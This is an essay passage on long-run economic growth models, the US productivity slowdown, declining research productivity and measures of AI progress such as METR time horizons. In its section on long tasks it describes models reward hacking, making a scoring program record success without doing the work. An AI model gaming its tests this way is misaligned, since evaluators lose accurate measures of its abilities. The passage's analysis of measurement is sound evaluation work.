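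In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson used De Long's series to test whether the economy grows exponentially for a long time and then switches to a much faster exponential. He tried two ways of joining the modes. The first adds several exponentials. The second has an extra parameter for each transition, which controls how sudden it is. Hanson preferred the second, which needs only three modes.

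| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In Hanson's model, farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly because the two competed for land and labour, while industry spread gradually because it also made farms more productive. Both versions of the model had an average error of less than 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

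The modes do better in the comparison, but they also have more adjustable numbers. A sum of four exponentials has eight, a size and a growth rate for each, while a simple hyperbola has only C and T. The industrial mode has also been a poor forecast. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 percent a year, and Hanson expected it to account for half of the world economy by 2020, but world output has kept growing at roughly 3 percent a year.

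Hanson then considered what another growth mode would look like. Farming had shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 250 and industry by about 140, so another change of this size would shorten it to about two weeks. In the abstract of his final version, Hanson gives the doubling time in days instead of weeks and says that the evidence only "weakly" suggests such a change within a century.

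His dates for the next transition show how weak the extrapolation is. Assuming the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, his preferred version of the model put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000. The version that adds exponentials gave 1963, 2032 or 2066. Two or three past transitions are too few to establish how long a mode usually lasts.

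### Roodman's random shocks

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) adds randomness to the smooth hyperbolic curve to account for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In its model, the growth rate of world output Y is roughly sY^B, where s and B are constants, plus a random shock at every moment. The effects of early shocks compound, because a good century makes the economy larger and a larger economy grows faster.

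B corresponds to φ − 1 in Sandberg's equation, so any positive B leads to a singularity, though it takes longer when B is smaller. Roodman estimates that B has been about 0.55 since 10,000 BC, so an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* summarised the result as a 50 percent chance that output becomes infinite before 2047. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model also gives a 50 percent chance of growth reaching 30 percent a year by 2043.

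These dates do not fit recent growth well. Without the shocks, the time left until the explosion is 1/(B × the current growth rate). If B is 0.55, an explosion in 2047 would require economic growth of almost 7 percent a year in 2020, more than twice the usual rate of recent decades. With actual growth of 3 percent, the formula gives a date around 2080, and only if growth starts rising again soon.

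Roodman doesn't treat the explosion as a forecast. He thinks a wide range of futures is possible, including collapse. He also points out that the average output across the model's futures is infinite because output becomes infinite in some of them. The average doesn't show what will probably happen, but it does show how strongly the model's results depend on its extreme cases.

### How much the early data can show

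In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that an equation with a few constants could describe an economy that has changed so much in ten thousand years. He also argues that the data from before the Industrial Revolution are too poor to show steady acceleration.

All sides agree that growth rose after 1700. Unlike rival explanations, the loop predicts that growth was already rising before then, so the early data matter most. In Kremer's table, growth averaged 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.061 percent from AD 1 to 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if the true population in AD 1 was 50 percent above the estimate, at 255 million instead of 170 million, the first rate would be 0.042 percent and the second 0.034 percent, meaning that growth slowed.

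An error of this size is quite possible. Von Foerster's formula, which came within about 7 percent of the estimates available in 1960, gives a population of only 95 million for AD 1. Estimates for dates before 10,000 BC are even less reliable. Kremer took his from an article by Edward Deevey, and Hanson (2000) notes that Deevey's estimates never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and cite no sources.

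Garfinkel considers Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to the hyperbola. History might also consist of three S-curves, with growth slowing in each era until a breakthrough started the next. He thinks growth in each era most likely varied irregularly below some rough maximum. He also collected radiocarbon studies, which estimate past populations from the number of dated remains. Roodman agrees with him that these studies suggest distinct accelerations in different regions as farming began there.

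Roodman accepts much of this criticism, partly because of his own test. He fitted his model to output from 10,000 BC to 1700 and found that it gave only about a 10 percent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. This is mild evidence that the Industrial Revolution was a real break rather than a steep part of the same curve. In the forum discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the hyperbola as simpler. He argued that a model with three eras has many more parameters, so any particular version of it was less likely to be right before anyone looked at the data. Garfinkel's supporters reply that historians have good independent reasons to believe in the farming and industrial revolutions.

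Separate growth modes could also lead to a singularity if each were a hundred times faster than the last and lasted for a similar number of doublings, as S-curves do when they arrive at ever shorter intervals. But this extrapolates from only two transitions, whereas the hyperbolic model at least includes a mechanism that researchers can examine.

### Why falling fertility broke the loop

The loop depends on extra output leading to more people, and it stopped doing so. Kremer's own model leads to this because technology improves faster as the population grows, but families can only have children so quickly. Eventually output grows faster than the population can, and income per person rises permanently.

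As societies grow rich, families choose to have fewer children. Higher wages mean that parents, especially women, give up more income for the time they spend raising a child, and parents also invest more in each child's education. Population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with income in rich ones. Von Foerster had expected that only a deliberate policy, a "peoplo-stat", could prevent overcrowding, but growth slowed in most places without one.

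Even if fertility had stayed high, the biology of reproduction would have ended hyperbolic population growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would need radical changes in how people reproduce. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls to ten years when the curve is 20 years from reaching infinity, so population would have had to depart from von Foerster's curve by about 2007 at the latest.

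Growth in world output sped up over ten thousand years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the past 150. Davidson explains both facts by the break in the link between output and population growth. While rising output fed population growth, the number of potential inventors could rise faster than exponentially. Once it stopped doing so, the cause of accelerating growth in technology was gone. In Jones's version of the model, technology grows at a steady rate only while the number of researchers grows exponentially, and its growth slows if that number levels off.

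### Whether automated research could restore it

If machines could do research, extra output could buy more researchers again, and building them would not take twenty years. Suppose L machines do all the work and all the research, output is A × L, and a fixed share s of output pays for more machines:

L′ = sAL and A′ = gLA^φ.

The growth rate of L is sA, so every improvement in technology makes the number of machines grow faster. This leads to a finite-time singularity even when φ is far below 1 and new ideas are getting much harder to find, because the number of researchers rises fast enough to compensate. Davidson makes the same point about more realistic models. Those with diminishing returns to research need a growing population to keep growth constant, but allow super-exponential growth if output can create more researchers.

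This argument doesn't depend on whether ancient growth followed a hyperbola. Someone could accept all of Garfinkel's criticisms and still believe it. Even if growth had followed a perfect hyperbola until 1960, that would not prove the argument, because machines may differ from people in ways that matter.

The main objection is that the equations omit the inputs machines can't supply. Factories need land, energy and metals, and some experiments take months no matter how many researchers there are. If any of these inputs is essential and scarce, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, like an extra farmer on the same field. Growth could still accelerate, but only if new ideas reduced the need for the scarce input quickly enough. Similarly, partial automation would have a weaker effect because the remaining human tasks would limit total output.

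Hanson's work suggests a further doubt, because many parts of the economy have grown much faster than the whole, but almost all slowed down when the size of the surrounding economy limited them. By his count, only farming and industry went on to raise the growth rate of everything else. Christiano considered what such a change might look like with AI. An automated sector that doubles every one or two years would add about 5 percentage points to overall growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. He thought the sector's dependence on the rest of the economy would probably prevent a more sudden jump.

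The long record of population and output can't show how strong these limits are, but it supports the claim that growth can accelerate for a long time when output creates more inventors, whether people or machines. The equations above would apply to AI only if it automated nearly all research and production, rather than speeding up parts of them.

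## Productivity and research since 1900

If technological progress is accelerating, it should show up first in the output of countries that already use the best methods available. Economists usually look at the United States, because poorer countries can grow quickly by copying existing inventions. American growth was fastest in the middle of the twentieth century.

### Growth by period

The economist Robert Gordon divides the American record into three periods in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016).

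| Period | Output per person, yearly growth | Output per hour worked, yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.84% | 1.79% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.41% | 2.82% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.77% | 1.62% |

Total factor productivity (TFP) slowed even more. Gordon estimates that it grew 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and only 0.57 percent from 1970 to 1994. It recovered to 1.03 percent over the next ten years, as businesses adopted computers and the internet, and then fell to 0.40 percent.

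Gordon attributes the fast middle period to inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electric power and the internal combustion engine. They changed almost every part of daily life, but many of these changes could happen only once, such as replacing a city's wells with running water. Passenger travel has hardly become faster since the first jet airliners. Progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and computing, which make up a smaller part of what people consume.

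This explains the past better than it predicts the future, because it doesn't rule out comparable inventions to come. Gordon expected output per hour to grow 1.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2040, but so far it has grown faster. The next table comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) and covers private nonfarm businesses, whose productivity usually grows somewhat faster than that of the whole economy.

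| Period | TFP, yearly growth | Output per hour worked, yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth has recovered from a weak period and is now close to its average since 1987 of 0.9 percent a year. TFP grew 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, according to preliminary figures.

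More recent figures for output per hour look stronger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports growth of 2.8 percent over the year to the last quarter of 2025. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) discusses a possible revival and a problem with the data on hours. If official counts leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working, they will understate hours and overstate output per hour.

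### What the statistics may miss

Many economists object that official figures undercount modern progress. Search engines and online maps cost users nothing, so they add little to measured output. Statisticians also struggle to separate a price rise from an improvement in quality when a new product replaces an old one.

These measurement problems are real, but they explain a slowdown only if they have become worse. Official figures also undercounted the benefits of antibiotics and electric light. If they missed one percentage point of growth a year in both 1960 and 2010, true growth would have been one point higher in both years, and the slowdown would have been the same size.

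In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson tested the objection that productivity statistics miss much of the value of new technology. He calculated that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace. Even the largest published estimates of what internet technology was worth to consumers came to less than a third of that sum. He also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more information technology.

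Other estimates also indicate that measurement error does not explain the slowdown. In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the official prices of computers and related products. This made the slowdown slightly larger, because the correction added more to growth before 2004, when the United States made more of its own computer hardware. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2019) estimated that statisticians had missed about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013 by misjudging the improvement in products that replaced older ones. This omission was large but did not grow enough to account for the slowdown.

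TFP is also an imperfect measure of technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that it includes the effects of efficiency, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses. If workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, TFP rises even if technology does not change.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that American TFP growth seems to have slowed because people expect it to be exponential when it is linear. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since, so the growth rate has fallen from 2.45 percent as TFP has risen. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) had already cited a comparison of total output in 20 countries that found linear growth in 15 and exponential growth in 5.

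The next table compares Philippon's straight line with an exponential that has the same values in 1947 and 1983.

| Year | Constant amount | Growth rate on the line | Constant percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| 1965 | 1.44 | 1.7% | 1.37 |
| 1983 | 1.88 | 1.3% | 1.88 |
| 2001 | 2.32 | 1.1% | 2.58 |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.9% | 3.54 |

The straight line and the exponential curve never differ by more than about 5 percent before 1983, so a good fit to those years can't show which is right. By 2019 the exponential is 28 percent higher. Philippon therefore fitted both to data from 1947 to 1983 and compared their forecasts with actual productivity from 1984 to 2019. The straight line stayed close, while the exponential ended far too high.

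He then repeated the exercise from every starting year since 1900, updating the trend as new data came in. For the United States, the exponential's typical forecast error was 24 percent larger than the line's at ten years ahead and 44 percent larger at twenty. The line also gave better ten-year forecasts in all 23 countries he tested. Even in Taiwan, where TFP grew fivefold between 1955 and 2017, its growth followed a nearly straight line.

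If TFP grows linearly, living standards grow faster than linearly, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment, which raises output per hour further. In Philippon's model, doubling TFP eventually multiplies output per hour by about 2.7. Living standards would therefore rise by a larger dollar amount each year, even though their percentage growth rate, the measure economists use, would fall towards zero.

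The yearly gain in American total factor productivity (TFP) has also changed. Philippon finds one break since 1890, around 1930, when industry was adopting electric power and the combustion engine on a large scale. With TFP set to 1 in 1890, the gain was 0.017 a year before the break. He gives 0.057 a year afterward, but TFP would have had to rise by about 0.07 a year to reach his figure of about 8 in 2019.

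He suggests that each such era begins with a general-purpose technology and that the chance of a new one is between 0.5 and 1 percent a year. The yearly gain in a new era depends on the level of TFP when the era begins, so growth can speed up from one era to the next while remaining linear within each. The estimate of 0.5 to 1 percent rests on only three breaks since 1650, two of them in British data, and does not predict when the next break will come or how large it will be.

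### Replies to Philippon

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Report likelihood ratios*, objects that Philippon never calculated how much more probable the data were under one model than under the other. It finds that the American TFP data since 1954 were about 50 times as probable under linear growth, but most of this advantage came from the size of yearly fluctuations. Under linear growth, shocks of constant size become smaller in percentage terms as TFP rises, and American growth did become steadier after 1954. When both models allowed for declining volatility, the ratio fell to 1.56, which would take someone from even odds to a 61 percent chance of linear growth.

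Philippon counts the steadier growth as a success for his linear model, which predicts it without any extra assumption. That is fair if one cause explains both the steadier growth and the shape of the trend. But growth could have become steadier for unrelated reasons, in which case its steadiness would not be evidence about the trend's shape.

The same post compares the two models using centuries of data on British output per person, allowing breaks at the dates Philippon had chosen. This time the data were 3,742 times as probable under exponential growth. The post warns against taking this number literally, because the fitting software may not have found the best fit for either model.

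Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, answered with a larger test on American data from 1890 to 2022. They began with a 90 percent probability that growth was exponential and updated it according to how accurately the exponential and linear models forecast ten years ahead. The probability of linear growth stayed near 10 percent until the 1970s, then rose almost to 100 percent. It also ended near 100 percent when they allowed breaks in the trend or, to address the objection about volatility, in the size of the shocks.

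Near-certainty is probably too strong. Ten-year forecasts made in successive years share nine of their ten years, so a century of them contains only about ten separate decades of evidence. Jones and colleagues reduced the weight of each forecast by a factor of four, partly to avoid false precision, but that may not be enough. They also acknowledge that they could not reject a curve between a line and an exponential. In a later abstract, Jones and colleagues call American growth "conditionally additive".

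The result also depends on the definition of productivity. If better education counts as part of TFP, Philippon's series is straight. If he removes education, the series bends slightly downward. It becomes straight again if he then treats technology as multiplying labour alone instead of labour and capital together. He found no statistical reason to prefer one straight version over the other.

The recent recovery is also too short to tell the curves apart. Jones and colleagues estimate that this takes about ten years when TFP grows 2 percent a year and measurements are off by about 1 percent. At 1 percent growth, the same formula gives twenty years, and the latest business cycle has lasted only six.

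Neither side's evidence shows that the American growth rate has been rising since the mid-20th century. The two sides disagree about whether the rate has held steady apart from temporary slowdowns or has been falling all along.

### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined the effort behind the growth. They split growth into two parts:

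growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. The measure of effort is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. A company that spends $10 million on research when that wage is $100,000 counts as employing 100 researchers, even if it spent some of the money on equipment.

Moore's law illustrates the decline in research productivity. Chip density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but the number of researchers needed to achieve each doubling grew more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level, halving roughly every ten years.

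"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. These figures imply that TFP growth fell by a factor of only 41/23, or about 1.8, so most of the fall in research productivity comes from the rise in effort. The paper found similar declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and individual firms.

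Steady exponential growth in output can thus depend on exponential growth in input. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) makes the same point about computers, with a formula that makes output proportional to computing power raised to a power γ (gamma). If γ were 0.05, doubling a country's computing power would raise its output by only 3.5 percent. But if computing power doubled every two years, it would add about 1.7 percent to output every year. Someone who looked only at output would see smooth exponential growth and might conclude that technological progress was sustaining itself.

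If research effort stops growing, the effect on productivity growth depends on how quickly research gets harder. One simple way to estimate this is to divide the growth of output by the growth of input, a method that *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) rates as rough. TFP has grown about 1.45 percent a year since 1947, and research effort has grown about 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, a 23-fold rise. The ratio is roughly one third, which implies a φ of about −2 in Jones's equation from the previous section. With that value, when technology doubles, each researcher adds only a quarter as much to it as before.

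If the number of researchers then stayed constant, with a φ of −2 and an initial growth rate of 1.45 percent, growth would fall to about 0.5 percent a year after fifty years. Technology would be 47 percent better than at the start, instead of twice as good, as it would be if growth had stayed at 1.45 percent.

### Objections about effort and ideas

The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark, and Philippon relays the same criticism of the Moore's law case. If density doubles every two years for forty years, the number of transistors added to each unit of area per year grows about a millionfold. Even with 18 times as many researchers, the number added per researcher grows about 58,000-fold.

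Both calculations are correct. A researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971 but contributed much less to the next doubling. The contribution to each doubling matters more for predicting how long exponential growth can last.

Measuring growth in amounts instead of percentages helps much less for the whole economy. If TFP has risen by a constant amount each year since the 1930s while research effort has grown 23-fold, each researcher's contribution has still fallen to about one twenty-third. Jones and colleagues accept that their straight-line account of TFP growth does not solve this puzzle.

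Philippon mentions one possible explanation, from work by Charles Jones. Suppose researchers draw ideas at random and only the best one is useful. For one common distribution of quality, the best of 10 ideas scores 2.9 on average, the best of 100 scores 5.2, and the best of 1,000 scores 7.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas raises the score by about 2.3. Linear progress would then need exponentially growing effort, even if the stock of possible ideas never got worse.

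The effort figures are also incomplete. Formal research spending leaves out much of the work that improves products, and data from before the Second World War are scarce. If inventors in small workshops went uncounted in the 1930s and their successors work in company laboratories, true effort has risen less than 23-fold, and the decline in research productivity could be considerably smaller. But for effort not to have risen at all, the uncounted effort of the 1930s would have to be 22 times the recorded effort.

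Another objection is that researchers now work on many more products, so total research effort could have grown even if each product were as easy to improve as before. Bloom and colleagues studied single products, such as computer chips, partly to test this. Research productivity fell within those too, so the growing number of products can't be the whole explanation.

### Huebner's innovation counts

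The physicist Jonathan Huebner had reached a bleaker conclusion in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. Innovations per person peaked in 1873 and had been falling since. American patents per person peaked in 1915. Huebner fitted a curve with a ceiling to these data and estimated that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit. He expected it to reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

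The futurist John Smart replied that much recent innovation takes place inside machines, where historians and the public rarely notice it. A redesigned engine controller may save more fuel than a famous nineteenth-century invention but never appear in a history book. Historians also need time to recognise which recent inventions were important, so any list they make will probably include too few recent ones.

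Another problem is that Huebner divides by world population, which more than tripled between 1900 and 1990 in Kremer's figures. Much of that growth was in countries with few laboratories. The number of important inventions per year could have tripled over that time without raising his result. His figures therefore measure inventions per person and do not show whether technology as a whole is advancing more slowly.

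The patent series has not followed Huebner's curve. By 2019, Americans were receiving more patents per person than in 1915. That is weak evidence of faster innovation, because changes in law and business strategy also affect how many patents people seek, but it undermines the idea that the 1915 peak marked the start of a permanent decline. Huebner's estimate of the ceiling also depends on whether he identified the curve's turning point correctly.

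### Are new papers less disruptive?

Researchers can use citations to judge discoveries without a historian's list. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied one such method to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023). They reasoned that when a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite it but stop citing the work it built on.

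Their measure, the CD index, sorts later works into three groups. Let a be the number that cite only the paper in question, b the number that cite both the paper and something in its reference list, and c the number that cite only something in its reference list. Then

CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c).

The index runs from −1, for work that only consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that replaces it. For example, it is 0.2 when a = 6, b = 2 and c = 12. Using citations from the first five years after publication, Park and his coauthors found that the average fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010.

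Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that missing data produced much of this result. If a database records no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The team checked samples of such records against the original documents and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents had references. When they removed the records without references, the decline disappeared for papers and became smaller for patents.

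A few false scores can greatly raise the average because genuine scores are usually close to zero. Suppose genuine scores always average 0.02, papers with missing references score 1, and the share of papers with missing references falls from 10 percent to 1 percent as databases improve. The overall average would drop by about 75 percent, from 0.118 to 0.030, although science had not changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a substantial decline remains even when they use the critics' dataset, measure and exclusions. They also found that 20 percent of the critics' sample was not research. This portion included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and comments, which seldom have references, and 254,000 reviews of products and artistic works. They added that nearly 100 studies have documented falling disruptiveness, some without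 using citations.

The first part of the reply is stronger. The obituaries show that the critics' data were untidy, but removing every record without references would also remove most of the obituaries. If a decline remains after that removal, missing references can't be its only cause. They could still have made the original decline look much larger than it was, and the check against original documents is still a good reason to distrust the figure of more than 90 percent.

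Changes in how scientists cite could also lower the index. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both a discovery and something the discovery cited. In the example above, if two of the six papers that cited only the new paper had each also cited one of its references, the score would have fallen from 0.2 to 0. Studies that find a decline using the same index share this problem, so their number adds little support.

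Even if average disruptiveness has fallen, breakthroughs need not have become less frequent. The 2023 paper found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents published each year stayed nearly constant, while the total number grew enormously. That pattern would be consistent with Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that each breakthrough takes more effort.

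## Whether AI progress is accelerating

Economy-wide productivity statistics measure AI progress poorly, because AI could improve for years before most firms reorganised their work around it. Researchers therefore test the models directly. The two series they cite most are the time horizon, from the research nonprofit METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both suggest that progress sped up around 2024. It is harder to tell whether it has sped up again since.

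### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and AI models, and defines a task's length as the time that people with the right expertise need to complete it. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and all involved software engineering or research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that a task's length strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

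Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the remaining steps. Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve that gives the model's chance of success for any task length, measured on a logarithmic scale. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + (T/h)^b),

where T is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, the chance is 50 percent. The next table shows a made-up model with a horizon of four hours and a b of 1.

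| Time a person needs | 2.4 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 99% | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

This model's 80 percent horizon is only one hour, and its 99 percent horizon is less than three minutes. METR publishes horizons at 50 and 80 percent but not at 99. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a 99 percent figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it.

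### The doubling time depends on the window

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the set of tasks in January 2026 and published doubling times for several periods. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) provided a further update in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and finds that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

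| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Approximate growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, old and revised tasks combined | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 105-fold |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 300-fold |
| Figure often given during 2026 | 4 months | 64-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 100-fold |

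A one-hour horizon grows to 13 hours after two years in the first row, and to 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, in the fourth.

Most of the difference between 196 and 89 days comes from the choice of starting year. On the old tasks, leaving out everything before 2024 cut the doubling time from 196 days to 109, and switching to the revised tasks then cut it to 89. If growth had been exponential, changing the starting year would have affected the doubling time only through random error, so the shorter doubling times are evidence that growth sped up. But a shorter window contains fewer models, so each has more influence on the slope.

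Two of METR's own estimates show how much one model can affect the calculated doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling every 113 days. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which gives doubling times from 182 days down to 76. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because a harder set of tasks would probably have lowered both models' horizons.

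Changing the tasks can also change the measured rate of progress. METR's revision lowered its estimate for the first version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320. This shortened the doubling time calculated between those two models from about 170 days to about 150.

Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equal in difficulty. This should have made horizons grow misleadingly fast between 2023 and early 2025, when the best models were passing through that range. Yet the horizon took about 174 days to double between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 113 days afterwards, on harder tasks. The uneven scale therefore does not explain the speed-up and, if anything, makes it look smaller than it was.

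The November figure suggests that the doubling time is no longer shrinking, since at about 110 days it is longer than January's 89. The two figures come from different tasks, so the difference may mean little. For now, the horizon data better fit exponential growth at a faster rate since about 2024 than growth that keeps getting faster.

### The same progress as a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, much like the study by Ho and colleagues described in the first section. Epoch AI dates a speed-up in the index to around April 2024. Since late 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

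Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, as a rule of thumb, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months. At the slower pace, the index would gain the same 14 points each year, while a one-hour horizon would grow to about 7 hours after one year, 49 after two and 340 after three. Ho and colleagues' scale showed the same contrast. The doubling times of 3.7 to 4.3 months are close to METR's, partly because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had tested.

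If the horizon's doubling time were shrinking, the index would bend upwards, as it did around 2024. The difference between 14 and 16.4 points could mark the start of a second bend, but it is only 17 percent, and the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any of these shapes describes capability itself, because no AI measure has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. A different scale could straighten the 2024 bend or make it sharper. This matters less for forecasting a specific quantity, such as the length of software task a model can finish.

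Revenue at least has a natural zero, and it reflects what customers will pay for. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 when he wrote. But he notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased.

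Adding two steady exponentials can produce this pattern. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined growth rate can approach tenfold but never exceed it.

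### Long tasks, cheating and saturation

METR's estimates are weakest for the newest models, which matter most for detecting acceleration. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. It also acknowledged that the latest models could already complete most of the suite. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than most tasks in the suite, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

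Another difficulty is that a model may cheat by making the scoring program record a success without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR changed or removed some tasks in January partly because they made this easy. Suppose a model passes half of its eight-hour tasks, but a third of those passes are cheats. If METR counts the cheats as successes, the horizon is eight hours. If it counts them as failures, the success rate on those tasks is one in three, and the horizon on the made-up curve above falls to four hours. The scoring decision would then change the horizon by one doubling, or about four months of progress.

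METR's tasks are also "cleaner" than most paid work, because a program can check the answers. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of an automatic test. The November update added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how well models do such tasks, but not how fast they are improving.

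### Success on real research work

Companies have begun to publish success rates from their own laboratories. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the type of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

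Naam uses such data to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the index and METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts predict.

The 33-fold gap weakens the forecasts less than the slow growth does. It equals about five doublings, so if AI performance on real work improved at the benchmark's pace, it would reach the same level 20 months later. Part of the gap also arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times faster.

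Growth in OpenAI's figures depends on the success rate used. Rough logistic curves through the two task lengths put the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is only slightly slower than METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80 percent horizon barely changed, from about 13 minutes to 16, because agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones.

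This calculation extends each curve well below two hours from only two points, so the 80 percent figures are especially uncertain. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate progress. Still, OpenAI's data suggest that the trends at 50 and 80 percent may differ on real work, although METR finds them similar on its own tasks.

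### A curve fitted to AI history

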